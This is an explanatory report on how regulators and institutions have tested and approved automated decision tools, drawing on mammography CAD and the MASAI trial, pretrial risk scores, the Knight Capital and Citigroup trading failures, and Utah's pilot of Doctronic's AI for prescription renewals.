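Medicare began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The first large study of its everyday use across many facilities appeared only in 2007. Fenton and colleagues analyzed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues published a comparison covering 323,973 women. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* also reports the main figures from that comparison.

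| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 study, before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| 2007 study, after CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| 2015 study, without CAD | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| 2015 study, with CAD | 85.3% | 91.6% |

In the 2007 study, the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was too large to be, and the biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. The 2015 study found no benefit on any measure. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so facilities that bought it may have differed from those that didn't. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues still expected the software to become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected problems.

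Extra payment gave hospitals a reason to buy CAD before anyone knew whether it helped. Medicare could have limited the payment to facilities that took part in a randomized trial, which would probably have settled the question years earlier.

### What the MASAI trial found

Researchers in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, ran such a trial for newer AI software. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. It therefore changed both how many radiologists read each examination and what they saw.

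*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found at screening come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

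| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. They estimated a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The software therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

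The higher sensitivity is less informative than it looks because only interval cancers count as misses here, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if interval cancers do not fall. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, such overdiagnosis is unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would help settle this, since women in the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

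The comparison of software versions found that the one used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of past examinations that preceded an interval cancer. From that figure alone, one would have expected a bigger gain than the trial found. In practice, a top score only sends the image to two radiologists, who may still see nothing wrong.

The same comparison found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A hospital that buys the newer version will be using software that the trial did not test. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, a hospital would also need a trial against single reading.

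### Kentucky's judges after the 2011 law

Kentucky introduced pretrial risk scores in the 1970s, but judges used them inconsistently. A 2011 law made the assessment mandatory. It also made release without cash bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise.

The economist Megan Stevenson studied what happened next. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The share who left jail changed less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, and that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the law. Part of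 the difference between the 13-point and 4-point increases is probably due to defendants who would otherwise have paid bail and left jail anyway.

The median judge granted release without cash bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others to almost nobody.

Stevenson and Doleac explain that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but rarely notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Kentucky elects its judges, and a score does not change that incentive. APPR, which promotes the PSA, blames poor implementation, citing a review of 73 studies in which assessment tools had only modest effects on professionals' decisions. Either way, Kentucky's judges were already neglecting the scores they had before the law passed, so lawmakers had a warning and could have asked the judges why.

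Virginia had a similar result in sentencing. It adopted a risk score statewide in 2002 to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison, but the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of the score varied widely.

### The Dane County trial

In 2017, Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA through a randomized trial run with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. This design avoided the weakness of before-and-after studies like Stevenson's. At a first hearing there, a court commissioner either requires cash bail or accepts a "signature bond", a signed promise to return.

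*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even. A clerk issued the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not manipulate them. PBS Wisconsin reported on one hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 in bail from a man with three pending cases. The commissioner called it "a close call", followed the PSA and accepted a signature bond.

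*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But the share of all defendants involved in new criminal activity did not differ significantly between the PSA group (28%) and the other group (27%), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

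An earlier analysis of 1,891 cases had found little overall effect on decisions, and commissioners accepted 705 signature bonds in each group. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions, as with Arkansas's care hours, so an approver should ask for the results at each score.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations for the lack of effect on outcomes. The PSA did not distinguish high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change little. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced missed court dates or new crimes. A court should therefore ask whether a decision affects the outcome before buying a score to inform it.

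The county ordered the right study but did not wait for the results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report. The trial found no harm, so the main drawback of not waiting was probably the staff time used. The Madison Times' *Dane County Board Moves to Reform Criminal Justice System* (2016) mentions funding for two clerks to prepare the assessments.

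### Whether the score improved judges' decisions

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Dane County decisions were correct. They counted a decision as correct if the commissioner required bail from someone who would have misbehaved without it, or accepted a signature bond from someone who would not have misbehaved.

Bail records cannot show how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If more of these people get a signature bond in the PSA group, fewer of them must be facing unnecessary bail.

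The interim figures illustrate the calculation:

| Share of all cases | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Signature bond, new criminal activity | 22.4% | 21.3% |

Unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points and mistaken signature bonds by about 1.1, for a total of about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). By a simple calculation, the margin of error is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement using slightly updated data. A trial of this size could still miss a modest benefit or harm.

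Commissioners decided differently from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24% when they had, so seeing it changed a net of about one decision in 18. Following every recommendation would have been worse than letting the commissioners decide on their own, because far more people, especially non-white defendants, would have faced unnecessary bail. Replacing the commissioners with a large language model also produced worse decisions.

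A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows that the same score can push judges the other way. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 cases that judges had decided from written files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. When it recommended release without cash bail, they ordered it in 20% of the cases where they had not seen the recommendation and 28% of the cases where they had.

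Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how a court weighs the consequences. Cash bail prevents some defendants from committing a crime, makes no difference to others, and leads a few to commit crimes they otherwise would not have. The more harmful a court considers cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. The court should choose its weights before seeing the results, so that it can't pick ones that favor the decision it wants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes from the wider literature that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

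### Randomly assigning cases before approval

An approver can copy the Dane County design almost anywhere. Staff run the system on every case but show its output in only a random half of them. The approver sets the target in advance, as in any prospective test.

The number of cases a study needs depends on what it measures. By conventional statistical standards, detecting a fall in signature bonds from 58% to 45% takes about 230 cases per group, while detecting a fall in new crimes from 28% to 25% takes about 3,400 per group. The first 12 months in Dane County supplied 1,891 usable cases, so a court of that size could learn within months whether judges respond to a score, but might need three or four years to learn whether crime falls.

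People can also carry what they learn from cases with the tool into cases without it. A judge who sees scores in half the cases may start to assess the remaining defendants by the same factors, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how differences in judges' responsiveness can bias the estimated effect. Assigning whole courts to use the tool or go without it reduces the spillover but requires more cases.

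Without a trial, an untested tool is usually used on everyone, which is roughly what happened with CAD. A trial limits it to half the people. Critics object that this either withholds a helpful tool from one half or exposes the other half to an untested one, but nobody knows before the trial whether the tool helps.

Defendants may also object to chance influencing their liberty, though it already does when a court assigns them a judge, as the differences between Kentucky's judges show. Jailing people at random would be indefensible, but in Dane County chance determined only what the commissioner saw, and the commissioner still decided every case. Defendants do not volunteer for such experiments, so an outside ethics board should review the plan, as Harvard's did for Dane County.

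Delay is a more serious objection. MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, and by then a newer version of the software existed. Planned interim results can help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, MASAI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. This showed that cancer detection had not declined, long before the data on interval cancers were complete.

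### Keeping some cases for manual decision

People's habits and the cases they handle keep changing after a trial ends. To address this, Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose "prospective benchmarking" in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. A US agency that adopts an AI tool would have staff decide a random sample of new cases the old way, then compare those decisions with the ones made using the tool.

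The Social Security Administration has software that looks for errors in draft decisions on disability claims. The agency could switch it off for a random set of claims to measure its effect. Engstrom and Ho criticize a different agency comparison, between offices that volunteered for a new way of grouping cases and offices that refused it. The offices that volunteered may be better managed, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the change.

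Benchmarking can also reveal whether staff are just accepting what the software suggests. It keeps their skills in use, supplies new data for updating the model, and sets a standard that a contractor's system must meet even if its code is secret.

Reserving cases for manual decision adds staff work, although Engstrom and Ho say the only drawback is that those cases do without the tool's benefits. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, reserves 2% of them, and needs an extra hour for each manual decision, the extra work comes to 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. The comparison also shows only that the two sets of decisions differ, and the staff may be the ones making the mistakes. To find out which set has more errors, independent reviewers would have to examine perhaps 500 decisions from each without knowing which involved the tool. If about 10% were wrong, they could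 measure the difference in error rates to within about four percentage points.

Claimants in the reserved sample may wait longer for their money. An agency can reduce the harm by exempting urgent claims, but then the benchmark won't measure how the tool handles them. For most claims, a short delay for one person in 50 seems justified to catch an error that could affect everyone else.

Agencies have little reason to look for failures in their own systems, so Engstrom and Ho doubt that many would do this voluntarily. They suggest that Congress or the president could require it, or that courts could reject as arbitrary an agency's decision to adopt AI without benchmarking evidence.

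### When "a human decides" counts as a safeguard

Agencies often cite human review as a safeguard, but Engstrom and Ho warn that staff with heavy caseloads and production quotas are tempted to approve whatever the software suggests. Their decisions then become more consistent, which can look like an improvement.

Two teams of reviewers can overrule the software equally often and leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each team overrules 100. A team that chooses at random corrects about 10 errors and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180 wrong decisions. A team that overrules 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones leaves 40.

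Dane County's commissioners were a safeguard because they avoided much of the unnecessary bail that would have resulted from following the PSA alone. They also had information that the PSA lacked, including a police account of the arrest and sometimes details from the defense lawyer about the defendant's job and family. But they decided about as well without the PSA, so their skill is not a reason to adopt it.

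A vendor or agency may claim both that the tool improves decisions and that human judgment protects people from its errors. If staff usually ignore the tool, as many Kentucky judges did, its errors do little harm, but it cannot help much either. If they usually follow it, its errors affect the people it scores. Both claims can be true only if staff follow the tool mainly when it is right, and the agency should have to show this with its own staff and normal caseloads. Until it does, the approver should require the software to be accurate enough to decide alone.

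## Limiting the losses when a trading algorithm fails

Trading algorithms usually decide without human review, because they can send hundreds of orders a second, too many for a person to check. Even so, the main US and European rules on algorithmic trading let firms approve their own algorithms without showing that the algorithms make good decisions. The rules do require firms to test the software, make someone responsible for it and limit the damage it can do.

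Regulators can leave the quality of a firm's trading decisions to the firm, because it loses money on bad trades. They worry more about an algorithm that fails so fast that it ruins the firm or disrupts the market.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Brokers had to comply with the SEC's 2010 rule on pre-trade controls, the Market Access Rule, from July 2011. About a year later, software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly 10% of trading in US-listed shares, went out of control. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

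Knight filled customers' orders with an automatic router, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

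In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old code's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The gradual rollout could not reveal the mistake because orders for the exchange's program did not arrive until August 1.

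That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

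Knight could still have prevented the loss that morning. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the fault while the router kept running, because they had no procedure for when to disconnect it. They also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

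Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### The controls Knight lacked

The SEC matched Knight's failings to three parts of the rule: (b) on controls and records, (c) on automatic limits, and (e) on reviews and certification.

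| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| (c) Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks on orders entering the router, but no comparison with the orders leaving it |
| (c) Controls that block orders above a preset capital limit | A screen that showed positions after the trades, with no automatic alerts or link to order entry |
| (b) Controls and procedures suited to the risks | No second check of new code, no retest of old code and no plan for incidents |
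| (b) A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate description |
| (e) A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| (e) A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

An automatic capital limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but trading continued after the limit was exceeded. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Even with an automatic stop at $200 million, a hundred times higher, the router would have run for only about 80 seconds and, by simple proportion, lost about $14 million.

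The chief executive signed the defective certificate in March 2012. According to the SEC, the wording was a drafting error that he did not notice, and he believed he was certifying that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed similarly worded statements for him. The correct wording would have made the certificate false and would not have prevented the loss.

The main weakness was Knight's original assessment of its controls. Staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal any that were missing. The chief executive could have asked what would stop the router if it kept sending orders by mistake, and the correct answer would have been that someone had to notice and switch it off.

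Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The case against Knight was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger incentive to check their systems.

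### What European rules require before and after launch

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, describes a firm's duties in much more detail. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

A firm must first write down how it develops and tests algorithms. Its method must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, contribute to disorderly trading, or stop working when markets are under stress. A person designated by senior management must then authorize each launch or substantial update.

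Next, the firm must run a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm works correctly with the trading venue's systems. An algorithm could pass this test and still repeat an order thousands of times, so the firm must also test the algorithm's wider behavior in an environment separate from live trading. The firm may use a vendor's or a venue's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

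Before launch, the firm also sets limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it may use. These limits should contain any fault that the tests missed.

Once the algorithm is running, pre-trade controls must block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages the firm sends. Another control, called a throttle, switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, and the strategy stays off until a designated employee switches it back on. A throttle on Knight's router could have stopped Power Peg early.

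The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The function cannot reverse completed trades, so someone has to use it quickly, and monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time and cost Knight about $850,000. Both the trader and an independent risk control function must monitor the trading. This is a sensible precaution, since Knight's staff had nearly an hour and a half to act on its emails and did not.

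Every year the firm assesses its own compliance. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also run a stress test at twice its highest message count and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months.

That target falls after a quiet half-year, even if a crisis is about to follow. The test also mainly measures capacity, and Knight's router sent millions of orders without difficulty. However, a stress test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring screen lagged and gave inaccurate reports when volumes were high.

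### When a changed algorithm needs a new test

Under RTS 6, someone designated by senior management must review every material change before it goes live, with a deeper review for larger changes. The firm must record what it changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, interprets "material" broadly. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) applies the term to any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risks or compliance with the rules. Examples include changing how the algorithm sets prices, using it in a new market, moving a risk limit, replacing a data supplier and retraining a machine-learning component.

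ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only if a change increases its typical order size by more than 10%. Ten successive increases of 5% would make orders about 63% larger without ever triggering a test. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested.

Removing a safeguard can be as dangerous as changing the algorithm. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes such a case at Citigroup's London broker. In January 2021, staff asked for the removal of some parent-order checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, removing them also disabled the check for duplicate child orders.

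In May that year, a client's order set off a loop that generated about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity. By the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the order, the system had created 1,066,493 child orders. The firm's own monitoring produced no alerts because they came from the disabled check. Citigroup could have found the bug in January by sending a duplicate order through a test system after the change.

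### How well firms certify themselves

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, examined self-certification at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and met the firms.

The review found that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Firms launched algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Most firms had a clear definition of a material change, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

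Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as the rules on IT outsourcing. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few market conditions. At some firms, compliance staff did not know enough about the technology to challenge the traders.

Firms that used algorithms from outside vendors relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some poorly understood how the vendors had developed the algorithms. As with Epic's sepsis model, the vendor's test conditions may not match those in which the buyer uses the product. A trading firm could check by running the algorithm, with the firm's own limits switched on, through data from the worst recent days in its markets.

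The FCA followed up with two of the ten firms through attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it has met a requirement. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, reports this and adds that the FCA had made no further data requests since the review. An attestation makes it harder for a firm to claim later that it did not know about a problem, but it is still the firm's own statement.

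The review also did not report how many erroneous orders got past the controls. To judge whether controls work, an approver needs to know how often each one blocked an order and the size of the errors that got through. ESMA expects firms to collect at least the first figure.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

The London broker had a much more serious incident a year after the order loop. On May 2, 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

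The trader checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. But a price feed was down, and the system had substituted a price of –1, so the field showed –58,000,000, roughly the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all at once. A final box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

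| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after blocks in the order entry system | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions during trading | About $25 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the orders | $1.4 billion |

The controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. An approver should therefore ask what share of an error the controls stop and how large an error they can still let through.

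The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the orders after 14 minutes. The monitoring desk had received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none of them on. A second monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation and followed up four hours later.

The algorithm that split up the orders worked as the firm expected, so further tests of it alone would not have helped. In London, Citigroup had no hard block (a limit that traders cannot override) on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, which stood at $4 billion in 2022. An approver who asked for the largest basket a London trader could send would have learned that there was no maximum.

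A control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move was also too loose. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error.

The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. The firm could have done this by entering an obviously oversized basket in a test copy of the connected systems and counting the orders that reached a simulated exchange.

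The PRA first raised concerns about Citigroup's controls in 2018 and repeated them in each of the next three years. In August 2020 internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks in the system later involved in the error. In March 2021, in a self-assessment the PRA had requested, Citigroup admitted weaknesses on all 11 issues the regulator had raised and listed 59 actions to fix them. Unlike Knight, which missed its problems in its self-assessment, Citigroup found many of its own but kept trading while it worked through the list. A regulator that accepts self-assessments needs to set deadlines for fixing the most dangerous gaps and restrict trading if the firm misses them.

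The FCA fined the London broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, which together exceeded the trading loss. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's German broker €13 million, as it announced in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports that BaFin held the German broker responsible even though it had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to the London broker.

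### What ESMA asks about AI

A sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022 led regulators to review pre-trade controls in 2024, and ESMA's briefing followed that review. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as a non-binding tool for national regulators.

Some of ESMA's advice would address the failures at Citigroup and Knight. It recommends that traders should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order details. It also expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders never add up to more than the parent order, a check that would have caught Knight's Power Peg.

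Neither RTS 6 nor the main EU law behind it mentions AI, and AI trading is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. ESMA therefore applies firms' existing duties to AI. It tells national regulators to examine how firms take AI into account in their yearly self-assessments. The law firm Macfarlanes' guide *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* advises firms to cover AI used alongside a trading system as well as AI inside it.

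Some firms use AI to produce trading signals that a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human involved. A firm that tests only the conventional algorithm could miss a faulty signal. ESMA wants firms to allow for such signals when they design their pre-trade controls.

ESMA also says that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. It bases this on the RTS 6 requirement that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. ESMA's briefing does not specify how good an explanation has to be.

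Limits matter more than explanations of an algorithm's orders for preventing huge losses, because a $4 billion cap on a basket blocks a larger order whatever the reason for it. Limits are less effective against market manipulation, since every order can be within them while the overall pattern misleads other traders. The FCA found that some firms considered such risks more thoroughly in surveillance after the trades than in testing.

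A firm could test how well its compliance staff understand a trading algorithm. They would write down how they expect it to react to events such as a sudden fall in prices or a missing data feed, and then run those cases in a simulator. If their predictions are often wrong, they do not understand the algorithm well enough to supervise it.

### Why containment suits trading

Serious failures show up quickly in trading. Knight's staff saw an unusually large position building up when the market opened, and Citigroup's trader noticed the error within 11 minutes. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, let automated fraud accusations continue for almost two years.

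Trading losses are also easy to measure. A computer can add up a firm's positions in real time and stop trading at a limit without evaluating individual trades. A benefits agency cannot count wrongful refusals this way, because a wrongful refusal looks like a correct one until someone investigates. The agency could cap the number of claims its software refuses each day, but people wrongly refused within that cap would still go without their benefits.

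The firm's own money is also at stake, but that incentive was not enough at Knight or Citigroup, perhaps because a firm that trades for years without a disaster can come to see better controls as an unnecessary expense. A firm also has less reason to care about the losses it causes other traders than about its own.

Even so, requiring a regulator to approve each algorithm would probably not have prevented either loss. Knight's new code worked on the seven servers that had it, and Citigroup's algorithm did what its designers intended. A regulator would have reviewed that software, but both failures arose in the systems and procedures around it. Firms also change their algorithms often, so reviewing every version would be slow and expensive.

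A stronger rule would require each firm to demonstrate its controls before it gets access to the market. The firm would try to send a runaway stream of orders and an absurdly large basket to a simulated exchange, and show an independent examiner that its systems stopped both. Neither the Market Access Rule nor RTS 6 requires this test, which would have exposed the missing limits at both firms. The test would also avoid one of the main objections to the CFTC's withdrawn Regulation Automated Trading, because firms would not have to disclose source code.

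Controls at individual firms cannot deal with every danger. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned in October 2026 that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). If many firms' algorithms react to the same news by selling, prices can collapse even if every firm stays within its own limits. The exchange then has to pause trading.

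## How AI agents have been approved so far

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions itself. Trading algorithms also act by themselves, but a firm can cap the value of their orders. No such cap can limit the harm from a wrong prescription, so when Utah approved an early medical agent, it relied on doctors, who would check all of the agent's decisions at first and a sample later.

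### What Utah allowed Doctronic's AI to do

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which the state suspends certain rules for a limited trial. In October 2025, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the program started in December. The state announced it on January 6, 2026.

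Normally only a licensed professional may authorize a prescription renewal. In Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology. But Doctronic needed the promise before it could use the system on patients, so in practice the state approved the system.

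The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, which left the decision to Utah.

The agent handles a request in five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo and matches the name to the patient.
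3. It checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. It asks the patient about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives, but not controlled substances or injections. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. Before launch, the state removed several riskier drugs from the list on the advice of clinical experts working with it. The list still included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

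### The evidence Doctronic offered beforehand

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the company compared its AI with board-certified clinicians. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. Both of Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study.

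Even an independent study of this kind would have tested the wrong task, diagnosing new problems in urgent care rather than renewing prescriptions. A renewal depends on whether a drug the patient may have taken for years is still safe and useful. Deciding that may require a kidney test result or a hospital record that the patient has forgotten or never saw. In March 2026 an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum called the evidence from before deployment limited, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

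Utah could have asked Doctronic to test its AI on prescription renewals before any patient used it. Doctronic could have taken several hundred past renewal requests from Utah clinics, including many that doctors had refused, and had actors play the patients. The refusals matter most because an AI that approved everything would agree with the doctors on every request they had granted. The test would have shown how often the AI renewed a drug when a doctor with the full record had seen a reason to stop it.

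### Whether doctors review 250 renewals for each drug class

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement sets a total of 250 patients across all drugs. It has no rule requiring doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, although Fortune (2026) reported one in January. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office agrees.

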